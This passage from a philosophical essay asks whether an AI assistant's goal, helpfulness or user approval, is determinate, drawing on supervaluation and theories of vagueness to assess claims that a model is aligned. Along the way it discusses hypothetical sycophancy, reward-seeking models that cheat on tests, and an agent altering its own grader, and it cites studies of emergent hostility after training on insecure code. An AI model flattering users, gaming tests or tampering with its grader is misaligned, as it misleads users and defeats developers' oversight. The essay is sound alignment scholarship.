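plus whatever it takes to state the goal. Either goal therefore gives a shorter description if one can state it in fewer than about 677 bits, and if H and A are equally easy to state, the two descriptions are equally short.

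The two goals tie only if no simple rule predicts the 120 contested choices. If the assistant helped all the engineers and flattered all the novelists, a rule that mentioned professions would predict every choice. Without such a rule, one could still call the goal a mixture and list which way the assistant goes in each of the 120 situations. The list takes only about 116 bits, though the description must also state both goals. The mixture may well be the most compact of the three descriptions, but it treats none of the 120 choices as a mistake, so it adds a third view of where the assistant goes wrong.

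A realist will want to look inside the model. Dennett's printing program contained perfect bars before the noise was added, and Jerry Fodor thought beliefs were like this, with a clean pattern in the brain and various sources of error on top. If the assistant contained a clean process for working out what would help, plus noise, its goal would be H. Dennett also describes a process that makes bars by scattering black dots in bell curves around five positions. It then repeatedly places a narrow window on the picture at random and changes every dot in it to the majority colour. This sharpens the edges of the bars, although no part of the process contained sharp bars to begin with.

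So Dennett's claim that no deeper fact decides depends on the order in an agent's conduct arising in something like this second way. He says only that Fodor's view goes far beyond the evidence, not that it must be false. Training adjusts a network in many small steps, and nobody writes a goal into it. That makes it plausible that the order in the assistant's conduct arose in the second way, but doesn't establish that it did.

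*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a stricter test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the pattern is well instantiated, a short program can compute the interpretation. This test could favour H over A if H were much easier to read off the network, but both might be equally easy or equally hard.

### Which mistakes would a better model stop making?

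Anyone with the complete list of the assistant's choices can predict its behaviour without mentioning a goal. If developers never changed their models, it wouldn't matter which candidate goal is right. But it would matter if they promised a new version with the same goal and fewer mistakes.

| Version | Choices that fit H | Choices that fit A |
|---|---|---|
| Present assistant | 940 | 940 |
| Half the mistakes removed, assuming H | 970 | 910 |
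| Half the mistakes removed, assuming A | 910 | 970 |
| All mistakes removed, assuming H | 1,000 | 880 |
| All mistakes removed, assuming A | 880 | 1,000 |

The promise is consistent with two quite different products. If every mistake were removed, an assistant with goal H would always tell users about the fatal flaw in their business plan, while one with goal A would always tell them what they want to hear. The designers accept H and reject A, so the difference matters for safety, even though both goals described the original assistant equally well.

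The same difficulty affects attempts to measure how models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether failures come from consistently pursuing the wrong goal or from acting incoherently. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the target, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, this share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

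They point out that bias exists only relative to a target, and their main measurements use tasks with known targets, such as exam questions and coding problems with automatic tests. Suppose instead that an assistant points out the flaw in a plan 90% of the time and praises the plan 10% of the time. We can score pointing out the flaw as 1 and praise as 0, and measure squared error. The target is then 1 if the goal is H and 0 if it is A.

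| Assumed goal | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| A | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 10% |

H describes the assistant as helpful with occasional slips, while A describes it as a flatterer that consistently gets flattery wrong. Other situations might make A look implausible, but this measure can't, because we have to choose the target before using it.

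An assistant can be made more consistent without anyone deciding which candidate goal is right. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from many runs of o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of runs and the bias stayed the same. Taking a majority vote over many replies would make this assistant point out the flaw almost every time. But voting only makes a model do more reliably what it already does most often. If the assistant already makes the same choice every time in each of the 120 contested situations, voting would change nothing there.

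### What further training would reveal

A realist can reply that the effect of further training is itself a fact. On this view, training the assistant further and seeing which 60 choices change would show which ones were mistakes.

But the result depends on the training. Rewarding the assistant for advice that turns out well would presumably remove the flattery, while rewarding it for high user ratings would remove the unwelcome remarks. Even the same answers can teach different habits, depending on the instruction that comes with them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths problems that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model picked up both habits. They then trained it on the same answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of each one. Tested without the instruction, the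 model replied in English, though still often in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model replied in Spanish with almost no capitals.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. They found a similar effect in models trained to write insecure code, which can become hostile to humans in unrelated conversations. Adding an instruction to be "a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced this hostility, though some prompts could still bring it out afterwards. These experiments show that the effects of training can depend on more than the model and the answers it learns from, though none of them tested H against A.

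Anthropic reports a similar contrast on its Alignment Science Blog. One kind of training reduced misaligned behaviour on the evaluation it targeted, but not on separate automated audits. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably improved alignment more widely, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. The effect of "more alignment training" on the assistant therefore depends on which training is used.

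A better proposal is that the realist could choose a privileged kind of change, such as letting the model reflect on its own conduct. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on how training selects for motives, concedes that its model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Suppose researchers show the assistant its replies in the contested situations. If it disowns the flattery however they word the question, and would correct it given the chance, that is a good reason to prefer H. Strictly, being shown its own replies is another situation that belongs among the 1,000, but it deserves more weight than the others because it concerns what the assistant treats as a mistake. The candidate goals could then tie on the number of correct predictions even though the relevant facts, taken together, favour H.

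Reflection might not help, however, because the assistant could disown its flattery when the questioner seems to value honesty and its blunt remarks when the questioner seems hurt. The realist would then need some other reason to think that one of these responses reveals the goal the assistant had all along.

### Explanation, trust and blame

Goals can also explain behaviour, as well as predict it. In *Two Black Boxes*, Dennett (1992) tells a fable about a program that receives a string of 10,000 bits and turns on a red or a green light. Given the same string repeatedly, it always turns on the same light, but almost always goes through different intermediate steps. The scientists in the fable can explain every step of every run, but they can't tell from this list of causes what the runs have in common. Attributing a goal can provide that kind of explanation, and H and A each do so for 940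 of the assistant's choices. They differ in which choices need a separate explanation as lapses.

Whether the goal matters for trust depends on what the model is trusted to do. A user who asks today's assistant to do a familiar task needs to know only how it behaves on such tasks. Someone thinking of giving a model new powers has to predict what it will do in new situations, where motives that produced the same conduct in training can lead to very different results. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* compares a model that seeks reward with one that has a patchwork of habits fitted to its training. Both cheat on tests when they can. As the reward-seeker becomes more capable, it has an incentive to find new ways of getting reward, while the patchwork is unlikely to pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently. The goal is unknown if the present models already differ in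 what they would do with more power, and closer to unsettled if that would depend entirely on how developers made them more capable.

Blame, however, can depend on which goal is right. Suppose that a user loses money after the assistant praises a bad plan. Under H this was an accident, and under A the assistant was doing what it aimed to do. If the goal is unsettled, there may be no answer to which of these the assistant did. We can still judge the developer's responsibility, because a developer who knew that the assistant would flatter users in 60 situations knew about the danger whichever goal one attributes to it.

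### Harmless ties and dangerous ones

Whether a tie matters therefore depends on what one wants to use the goal for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a precise test for a related problem, in which an algorithm tries to learn a reward function from data. Let *f*(*R*) be everything the data would reveal if the reward function were *R*, and let *g*(*R*) be what one wants to work out from it, such as the best policy. The data leave no harmful ambiguity if, for any two reward functions,

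*f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂)

Some differences between reward functions pass this test whenever *g* is the best policy. One can give every state *s* a value Φ(*s*) and change the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ to

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much the agent discounts later rewards. What the agent gains on entering a state, it pays back on leaving. Over a whole course of action the additions cancel, except for an amount fixed by the starting state, so the same policies remain best in every environment. An argument over whether a model optimises *R* or *R*′ is harmless for anyone who cares only about which policy is best. So is the question of whether the frog aims at flies or at flies-or-dots, as long as its pond contains nothing that would make the difference matter.

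Other differences are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues note that any change to the rewards for impossible moves leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the assistant has no way to alter its grader. Its best policy is then the same whether the reward function ranks altering the grader above everything else or below everything else. A later version with wider access to the developer's computers could be able to alter the grader, and the best policy would then be to do so under the first function and to avoid it under the second. If the present model has a definite disposition about how it would use that access, the developer should try to find out which function fits it better. If it has none, what the later version does will depend on how the developer builds it.

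Whether the goal is H or A doesn't matter for predicting what the present assistant will do, but it does matter when a developer uses H to decide which outputs are bugs or to forecast what a more reliable version will do. The developer can avoid relying on either goal by specifying exactly what further training will reward, then testing the new model in situations where H and A call for different behaviour. This would not show that the original assistant's goal was H.

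Dennett holds that when two patterns are equally real, an observer can choose between them on practical grounds. A developer might take that as permission to attribute H and call the assistant aligned. But Byrne points out that an ideal interpreter, faced with two physically identical subjects in identical surroundings, would not say that one has a certain belief and the other lacks it, even if the evidence allowed either reading. The interpreter would say it is indeterminate whether each subject has the belief. By the same reasoning, one developer's preference for H and another's for A can't give two identical copies of the assistant different goals.

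## Is "this model is aligned" true, false or neither when several goals fit?

If two developers attribute different goals to the same assistant, one H and the other A, they disagree about whether it is aligned, because its designers accept only H. But they still agree that it is aligned if its goal is H, and that H and A are not both its goal. Supervaluation is a method for finding the sentences on which such people have to agree. Philosophers devised it for names that refer to nothing and for vague words such as "bald", so applying it to H, A and S extends their theories to a new case.

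### Gaps without a new logic

Bas van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, considers the sentence "Pegasus has a white hind leg". Pegasus doesn't exist, and van Fraassen can find no plausible reason to call the sentence true or to call it false. If it is neither, it has a truth-value gap, which seems to conflict with classical logic, where every sentence is true or false. Yet "Pegasus has a white hind leg or he doesn't" still looks like a logical truth.

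Van Fraassen's solution is to fill each gap in every possible way and see which sentences keep the same truth value throughout. For example, suppose a language has one predicate, F, and two names, *a* and *b*. Everything that exists is F, *a* names something, and *b* names nothing. The facts make "*a* is F" true but don't determine whether "*b* is F" is true. So there are two classical valuations, one that makes "*b* is F" true and one that makes it false. A classical valuation gives every sentence a truth value and obeys the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not".

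| Sentence | First valuation | Second valuation | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is F | True | True | True |
| *b* is F | True | False | Gap |
| *b* is not F | False | True | Gap |
| *b* is F or *b* is not F | True | True | True |
| Everything is F | True | True | True |
| If everything is F, then *b* is F | True | False | Gap |

The supervaluation gives a sentence a truth value when all the classical valuations agree on it, and leaves a gap when they differ. Every truth of classical propositional logic is true on all of them, so it is also true on the supervaluation. A language can therefore have gaps without needing a new logic.

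In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Kit Fine applied the method to vague words, whose meanings he regards as incomplete. Suppose somebody defines a number as "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and says nothing else. The definition leaves open whether 14 is nice, and no hidden fact about 14 settles it. We could complete the definition either way without contradicting it.

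A completion is admissible only if it respects the clear cases and the logical connections between words, such as the fact that nothing counts as both pink and red. Fine's example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are all indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, but "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. This rules out adding a third truth value, "indefinite", with a fixed table for "and", because both conjunctions join two indefinite sentences and the table would have to give them the same value. Supervaluation gives the right answer for each, since no admissible completion makes the blob both pink and red, and only some make it pink and small.

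A sentence is supertrue if it is true on every admissible completion and superfalse if it is false on every one. Fine identifies truth with supertruth, on the principle that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". He also adds an operator, D, which we can read as "determinately":

D*p* is true if and only if *p* is true on every admissible completion.

It is unsettled whether *p* when neither D*p* nor D(not-*p*) is true.

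### Newton's "mass"

In 1973 the philosopher Hartry Field found a similar gap in a scientific term. Newton's physics has a single quantity called mass, but Einstein's has two candidates for it. A body's proper mass is the same at any speed. Its relativistic mass, which is its total energy divided by the square of the speed of light, grows with speed. At 60% of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 1 kg has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg. At the speed of an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion, and Newton never had to measure the mass of anything moving fast enough to tell them apart.

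Field argued that nothing about Newton's use of the word made it refer to one of these quantities rather than the other. He said it partially denoted each. A sentence containing it is true if it is true on both readings, and false if it is false on both.

| Sentence | "Mass" as relativistic mass | "Mass" as proper mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | True | False | Gap |
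| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | False | True | Gap |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass does not depend on speed | False | False | False |
| At any given velocity, a body with twice the mass has twice the momentum | True | True | True |

Newton's mechanics can thus be false as a whole even though neither of the first two sentences is false by itself.

The word "goal" may be in a similar position. People learned to use it for humans and animals, in which whatever governs behaviour is usually also the standard by which the creature corrects itself. In the CoinRun agent the two differed, because the actor ran through the wall that the critic valued. People using the word earlier had not needed to decide which of the two it meant.

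Fine has since proposed a different approach, which treats vagueness as a feature of a whole range of cases, such as a row of men each slightly balder than the last. That may be right about baldness, but "mass" had a gap without any such range, and a choice between H and A doesn't require one either.

### Applying it to H, A and S

Suppose that the facts about the assistant leave H, A and S all open. To find the status of a sentence, we take each admissible attribution in turn, treat it as correct, and see whether the sentence comes out true. (What makes an attribution admissible is a large question in itself, and "admissible" may have borderline cases of its own.)

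| Sentence | If H | If A | If S | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal is H | True | False | False | Gap |
| It is aligned | True | False | False | Gap |
| It is not aligned | False | True | True | Gap |
| It is aligned or it is not | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| It is aligned if and only if its goal is H | True | True | True | Supertrue |
| Its goal is both H and A | False | False | False | Superfalse |
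| It is determinately aligned | False | False | False | Superfalse |

The fifth row is like the connection between pink and red. The designers accept only H of the three goals, so deciding whether the assistant's goal is H also decides whether the assistant is aligned.

"It points out the flaw in this business plan" would have the same truth value in all three columns, because every admissible attribution of goals has to fit the same dispositions. So a company that uses "aligned" only to mean that a model behaves well doesn't face this gap, though it may have to say how well a model must behave to count as aligned.

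Let *G* be the set of admissible attributions and *O* the set of goals that the designers would accept. Provided *G* has at least one member,

- "it is aligned" is supertrue if every member of *G* is in *O*;
- it is superfalse if no member of *G* is in *O*;
- otherwise it falls in the gap.

The proviso matters because if *G* were empty, every sentence would be true on all its members, so a thermostat with no goal could count as aligned. For a system with no goal, we should treat "it has no goal" as the only admissible attribution, which makes "its goal is acceptable" false.

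Whether a model is aligned can therefore be settled even when its goal is not. Suppose the only admissible attributions are H and a slightly more cautious version of H, and the designers said beforehand that they would accept either. "Its goal is H" is then neither true nor false, but "it is aligned" is supertrue. Similarly, if none of a model's admissible goals is severely bad, the model is determinately not severely misaligned, even if it is neither aligned nor misaligned. A claim like Anthropic's, that severe misalignment is very unlikely, could thus be true even if no fact determined the model's exact goal.

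A second assistant's conduct fits A and S but not H. It is misaligned on both remaining attributions, so "it is not aligned" is supertrue, but "its goal is A" and "its goal is S" each remain neither true nor false. Its designers know that it has a fault, but there may be nothing further to know about which fault it is, just as a piece of land between two villages may clearly lie outside the city without clearly belonging to either village.

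H can be ruled out in two ways. If researchers discover a disposition that H doesn't fit, then H was never admissible, and anyone who thought that "it is aligned" was in the gap was mistaken. If instead everybody adopts a stricter definition of "goal", the sentence really was in the gap before, and the decision has closed it. Fine requires that such a decision never change the value of a sentence that was already true or false, because he wants old records to stay true as a language develops. An assurance that was supertrue when a company published it would therefore stay true after any later decision that only made "goal" more exact, while an assurance in the gap might become false.

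### "Better aligned than its predecessor"

Companies often compare a new model with the previous one, and vague words can support definite comparisons. It may be unclear whether Herbert is bald, but if he is, so is any man with fewer hairs. In the same way, "the new model is better aligned than its predecessor" can be supertrue even if "the new model is aligned" is neither supertrue nor superfalse.

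Suppose ordinary usage permits two rules for using the word "goal", designers rank H above A and A above S, and the rules apply as follows.

| A model's goal is whatever | Predecessor's goal | New model's goal | Is the new model better aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| governs most of its choices | A | H | Yes |
| it treats as the standard when it corrects itself | S | A | Yes |

The new model is better aligned on both rules, so "the new model is better aligned" is supertrue. "The new model is aligned" is true only on the first rule, so it is neither supertrue nor superfalse.

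This depends on applying the same rule to both models. Someone who judged the predecessor by its choices and the new model by its self-correction would conclude that both had goal A and that nothing had improved, but they would be using "goal" in two senses. Fine's logical connections rule out such combinations, just as they rule out drawing the line for "bald" in one place for Herbert and in another for his neighbour.

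If the indeterminacy doesn't come from the word "goal", there may be no such link. Suppose "goal" has an exact meaning, and it is unsettled, for each model separately, whether its goal is H or A. Then we have to consider all four combinations, including the one in which the predecessor has H and the new model has A, so the comparison is neither true nor false, even if the new model behaves better in every test anyone has run. A company can still report the difference in behaviour, as Anthropic did with its sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2, because that comparison doesn't depend on either model having a goal.

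### Other theories of the gap

Supervaluation suits semantic indecision best, because it attributes indeterminacy to words whose meanings aren't fully settled. Other theories attribute it to something else, and they differ on whether indeterminate sentences can be neither true nor false.

Epistemicists hold that "it is aligned" is either true or false, even if nobody can find out which. They think that even a word like "bald" has an exact boundary, and Timothy Williamson, who defended their view in a 1994 book, gave a reason why nobody could locate it. The word's meaning depends on how people use it, and slightly different use would have shifted the boundary without anyone noticing. Somebody who guessed the right boundary would therefore be right only by luck, and a lucky guess isn't knowledge. On this view, "goal" already has an exact meaning that makes one of H, A and S correct for the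 assistant, but no experiment could show which. Epistemicists still have to explain how our loose use of "goal" could have fixed such a boundary, and it is much easier to believe that it didn't.

Elizabeth Barnes and Robert Williams (2009) offer a theory of worldly indeterminacy in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*. They imagine a foetus called Fred at an intermediate stage of development, and suppose it is unsettled whether he has the mental capacities that would make him a person. On their view, Fred either is a person or isn't, with no third status in between, and the world leaves it unsettled which. They take this unsettledness to be basic, with no further explanation in terms of words or knowledge.

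Barnes and Williams reason about indeterminacy using possible worlds, which they treat as complete and exact descriptions of how things might be. Some of these worlds do not determinately misrepresent reality. If it is unsettled whether Fred is a person, he is a person in some of those worlds and not in others. A claim is determinate if all of those worlds agree on it. So far this resembles Fine's method, with worlds in place of completed meanings. But for Barnes and Williams, a claim is true if it holds in the actual world, even if it doesn't hold in all the others. The actual world is one of those that do not determinately misrepresent reality, though it is unsettled which one. "Fred is a person" is therefore either true or false, but it is unsettled which.

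Barnes and Williams's theory would fit the model that chooses its words by radioactive decay and never sees the business plan, since "goal" is already exact in that example. In his 1975 article, Fine already had doubts about extending his own solution to such cases. Suppose you press your eyes and see stars. Fine thinks "I see many stars or I don't" should be true if it vaguely describes a precise experience, but not true if it precisely describes an experience that is itself vague. Barnes and Williams disagree about the second case, since each of their worlds is exact and contains either many stars or not many.

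In *Being Metaphysically Unsettled* (2011), Matti Eklund points out that Barnes and Williams are committed to some truths of the form "*p*, and it is indeterminate whether *p*". For the assistant, either "it is aligned, and it is indeterminate whether it is aligned" is true or the corresponding sentence about misalignment is. Both sound wrong. If the assistant is aligned, then a world in which it is misaligned seems to conflict with the facts. Barnes and Williams can answer that there is a conflict only if it is determinately aligned, but Eklund doubts that we can make sense of the difference between being aligned and being determinately aligned.

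He also suspects that the dispute with Fine is largely verbal. Given the range of admissible worlds, we can define one word that applies to a sentence only if it holds in all of them, and another that applies to a sentence exactly when things are as it describes. He sees little reason why it should matter which of these we call "true".

Barnes and Williams, in *Response to Eklund*, reply that truth matters in other ways, since belief aims at it, knowledge requires it and valid arguments preserve it. They also think it reasonable to keep classical logic where possible, because so much successful science assumes it. They have a point about belief. On Fine's view, someone who knows that "it is aligned" is neither true nor false knows that it isn't true, and so seems to have no reason to give it any credence, whereas on theirs one can give it some credence because it may be true. But their view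 gives the developer no more right to assert it, since nobody can know something unsettled.

Jessica Wilson has a third approach, based on the difference between general and specific properties. Being coloured is a general, or determinable, property, and being scarlet is a more specific way of being coloured. On her account, a thing is indeterminate in some respect if it has a general property without having exactly one of the specific properties that fall under it. In *Metaphysical Indeterminacy in the Multiverse*, Wilson and Calosi (2021) apply this to an electron that travels from its source to a detector when nothing determines which of two slits it went through. The electron has the general property of having made the journey, but no unique route.

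The assistant might similarly have the general goal of satisfying its users, but neither the specific goal of helping them (H) nor that of winning their approval (A). "Its goal is H" would then be false. "It is aligned" would also be false if alignment requires a specific goal that the designers accept. Alternatively, the assistant might have goal H relative to one set of circumstances and A relative to another. We would then have to ask in which circumstances it was aligned.

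Wilson and Calosi see it as an advantage that this account explains indeterminacy with familiar kinds of property and doesn't make any sentence indeterminate. They also object that Barnes and Williams use worlds that have to be completely precise, which one interpretation of quantum mechanics doesn't allow. A trained model may raise the same problem. If an assistant's goal was never more specific than satisfying its users, a description that gives it a more specific goal adds something that wasn't there.

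The remaining option is to let truth come in degrees. On a common version, "and" takes the lower of two degrees, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts from 1. If "its goal is H" and "its goal is A" are both true to degree 0.5, then "its goal is both H and A" is also true to degree 0.5, though the two goals exclude each other. This is Fine's argument about pink and red, applied to goals. Nicholas Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, complains that philosophers keep repeating it even though others have rebutted it several times. One could instead give each admissible attribution a weight and add up the weights of those on which a sentence is true. "Its goal is both H and A" would then get 0, but this approach would be an addition to supervaluation, not a theory of degrees of truth in this sense.

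| Theory | "It is aligned" | "It is aligned or it is not" | "Its goal is both H and A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Neither true nor false | True | False |
| Williamson | True or false, but nobody can know which | True | False |
| Barnes and Williams | True or false, but unsettled which | True | False |
| Wilson and Calosi, no specific goal | False | True | False |
| Wilson and Calosi, goals relative to circumstances | True in some circumstances, false in others | True in each | False in each |
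| Degrees of truth, with both goals at 0.5 | True to degree 0.5 | True to degree 0.5 | True to degree 0.5 |

None of these theories makes "it is aligned" simply true and knowable, so a developer's flat assurance would be unwarranted whichever one the developer accepts. The choice of theory matters more for the claim that the assistant is misaligned. That claim would be true on the version of Wilson's account in which the assistant has no specific goal, but on Fine's view it would also go too far.

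### An "or" with neither half true

On Fine's view, "its goal is H, A or S" is true, but none of the three individual attributions is true. Many people find this hard to accept, because if somebody says that the keys are in the car or the kitchen, we expect them to be in one of those places.

Fine compares this with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whether "bank" means a riverside or a place that keeps money. But "John went to the bank" is false on the second meaning and "John didn't go to the bank" is false on the first, so neither is true on both. Nobody concludes from this that ambiguity refutes logic. Fine thinks the objection confuses being true on one exact meaning with being true on all of them. On any one meaning, a true "or" sentence has a true half, but which half is true can vary between meanings.

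This seems a good enough answer for logic, but ordinary listeners may still draw the wrong conclusion. Told that the assistant is either aligned or not, they will probably assume that there is a fact waiting for researchers to discover. Here is an argument for that assumption:

1. If the assistant is aligned, then it is determinately aligned.
2. If it is not aligned, then it is determinately not aligned.
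3. It is aligned or it is not.
4. So it is either determinately aligned or determinately not aligned.

On Fine's view, whenever "it is aligned" is true, so is "it is determinately aligned", since both require truth on every admissible attribution. One can therefore infer the second from the first. The same goes for "it is not aligned". But the conclusion is false when the assistant is in the gap, although line 3 is true. Roberts, in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, uses a similar argument about a borderline bald man to show that supervaluationists have to restrict proof by cases, a standard rule of classical logic. (Stated as "if" sentences, lines 1 and 2 are not themselves true in the gap, which is a further departure from the usual rules.)

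The restriction affects only arguments that use "determinately" or a similar term. Suppose the assistant would leave its activity log alone whether its goal was H, A or S. We can still conclude that it would leave the log alone. A safety argument can therefore go through each admissible goal in turn, as long as no step assumes that one of them is determinately correct.

Normally, "it is aligned" is true if and only if it is aligned, but supervaluationists who identify truth with supertruth also can't accept every sentence of that form. Barnes and Williams add that "it is aligned but not determinately aligned" can never be supertrue, and neither can "it is misaligned but not determinately misaligned". Yet when the assistant is neither determinately aligned nor determinately misaligned, the sentence that joins these two with "or" is supertrue. So Fine has to accept a disjunction even though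 both halves are contradictions by his own standards.

Roberts thinks that supervaluationists can avoid truth-value gaps by denying that truth is supertruth. They would keep the range of admissible meanings and the explanation of "determinately", but hold that every sentence is true or false. Williamson argued that a position of this kind turns into epistemicism, which Roberts denies. If Roberts is right, supervaluationists can keep much of their theory without its most awkward consequences. However, they could no longer say that "it is aligned" is neither true nor false when several goals fit. They would say that it is one or the other but not determinately either, which is close to Barnes and Williams's view.

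### Does making a word exact change its meaning?

Jerry Fodor and Lepore, in *What Can't Be Evaluated, Can't Be Evaluated*, argue against completing a vague word by giving it a sharp boundary. Suppose Al has hair on one ninth of his head, and there is no fact about whether that makes him bald. Fodor and Lepore argue that no discovery about Al or the world could show that men with that much hair are definitely bald. They take it to be a conceptual truth, one that holds because of what "bald" means, that such men are borderline cases. Supervaluation is supposed to respect conceptual truths, which is why no admissible completion counts a blob as both pink and red. But every completion counts Al as either bald or not bald, which conflicts with the conceptual truth that he is a borderline case. They conclude that each completion describes a different language that merely looks like English.

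The objection applies closely to the assistant. If all the facts about it and the principles governing the word "goal" don't settle whether its goal is H or A, they don't settle this for any other system exactly like it either. Anyone who treats the assistant's goal as H seems to have stopped using "goal" in the ordinary sense.

Fine holds that a word's meaning already includes the ways in which the word could become more exact. He compares a vague word to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it. Following the notes leaves it the same picture, and making the word more exact in these ways leaves its clear cases as they were. Fodor and Lepore reply that preserving the clear cases isn't what preserves meaning. If a calendar reform skipped a day, "Tuesday" would apply to different dates but mean the same. If the reform abolished Tuesdays and left a six-day week, the words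 for the days would change meaning, because it is a conceptual truth that a week has seven days.

Supervaluationists can give a better reply by using the operator "determinately". The conceptual truth about Al is that it is unsettled whether he is bald. Under Fine's rule, we evaluate that sentence on one completion by looking at all of them. Since they disagree about Al, the sentence is true on every completion, including those on which he is bald. The drawback is that on some completions Al is bald and it is unsettled whether he is, the combination that Eklund found so odd. But that combination is not true on all completions, so Fine never has to assert it.

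Fodor and Lepore would probably insist that the conceptual truth is stronger, and that a borderline man can't be bald on any reading that keeps the meaning of "bald". They also ask what being "true on a completion" has to do with being true, if a sentence that can't be true can still be true on a completion. Fine can reply that truth on a completion shows whether the truth of the larger sentence depends on a choice that speakers have never made. This explains why the method is useful, but it may not satisfy someone who wanted an account of what vague words mean.

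Their objection is weaker when the indeterminacy isn't in the words. They trace the appeal of supervaluation to cases such as "the present king of France is male", which lacks a truth value only because France happens to have no king. We know how the world would have to change for the sentence to have a truth value, and the words could keep their meanings. The model that never sees the business plan is more like this, because somebody could show it the plan without changing how the example defines "goal".

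In an ordinary assurance, a company can avoid the dispute by replacing the vague word. It might define one goal as what governs most of a model's choices and another as the standard by which the model corrects itself, then claim that both are acceptable. Each claim has an exact meaning, so its truth doesn't depend on any theory of vagueness. The company would also have to show that these are the definitions that matter. Without that, a model could count as aligned for the purposes of a system card much as ketchup, in Fodor and Lepore's example, can count as a vegetable for the purposes of a school lunch programme.

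## Which goal attributions are admissible?

Suppose two auditors agree on every fact about the invented assistant and on which goals its designers would accept. One counts H as the only admissible attribution and reports that the assistant is aligned. The other also admits A and reports that "it is aligned" is neither true nor false. Both follow the same rule, so they disagree only about *G*, the set of admissible attributions.

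Adding goals to *G* can turn a verdict into a gap, but never the reverse. If *G* is so wide that it contains a goal of harming users for every model, no model is determinately aligned, however well it behaves and however well people understand it. If *G* also contains an acceptable goal for every model, no model is determinately misaligned either, so the method returns a gap every time. A set that is too narrow is just as useless. If a developer admits only H, that choice alone makes "it is aligned" true, even of a model that habitually flatters.

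So we need constraints that exclude absurd goals without excluding bad ones just because they are bad.

### Why fit is not enough

The obvious constraint is predictive fit. An admissible attribution has to predict, with few mistakes, what the model does and what it would do. This excludes S for an assistant that would usually write the correct program even when a faulty test penalises it. To apply the constraint, we have to be able to say how many mistakes are too many. Predictive fit also has to mean more than compatibility with the model's behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward function giving the same reward everywhere makes every action optimal, so no behaviour could conflict with it. We can exclude such a function by requiring that a goal make the model's actual choices more likely than they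 would be by chance.

Even then, fit admits some very strange goals. The philosopher Hilary Putnam is known for an argument about words that explains why. Pair London with Sydney, and let "London" name Sydney and "Sydney" name London. Then adjust every other expression to compensate, so that "is in England" applies to a city exactly when its partner is in England. "London is in England" is still true, because it now means that Sydney's partner is in England. Every other sentence keeps its truth value too. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, examines arguments of this kind, which conclude that there is no fact about which of the two cities "London" refers to. (This is Robert Williams, who later developed a theory of worldly indeterminacy with Elizabeth Barnes.)

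The same trick works on goals if we change a model's beliefs to match. Here are two interpretations of the assistant with the flawed business plan, using invented numbers:

| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome it wants (value 1, the other 0) | User better off | User worse off |
| Probability it gives that outcome if it points out the flaw | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability it gives that outcome if it praises the plan | 0.2 | 0.2 |
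| Expected value of pointing out the flaw | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected value of praise | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The swapped assistant wants to hurt the user and thinks, wrongly, that honest advice does the most damage. In general, let *P*(*o* | *a*) be the probability an agent gives to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, let *U*(*o*) be how much it wants *o*, and let σ be any one-to-one rearrangement of the outcomes. Define

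*P*′(σ(*o*) | *a*) = *P*(*o* | *a*) and *U*′(σ(*o*)) = *U*(*o*)

The expected value of every action, Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) · *U*(*o*), is then the same under both interpretations, so they predict the same choices. Questioning the assistant can't show which interpretation is correct, because its answers are also choices, and both interpretations predict the same answers.

The requirement that agents take the means to their ends excludes Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner, but the swapped assistant satisfies it. If fit and coherence were the only constraints, *G* would contain a malicious goal for every model.

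### Making the agent reasonable

Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020) proposes that the right interpretation of an agent is the one that makes it most rational overall, which includes responding sensibly to reasons as well as choosing coherent means. *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (Pautz, 2021) illustrates the proposal with Sally, a prehistoric human who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Saying that she believes there is a chunk of mud in front of her and intends to eat mud would explain her action, but that belief would be unreasonable for someone looking at a tomato.

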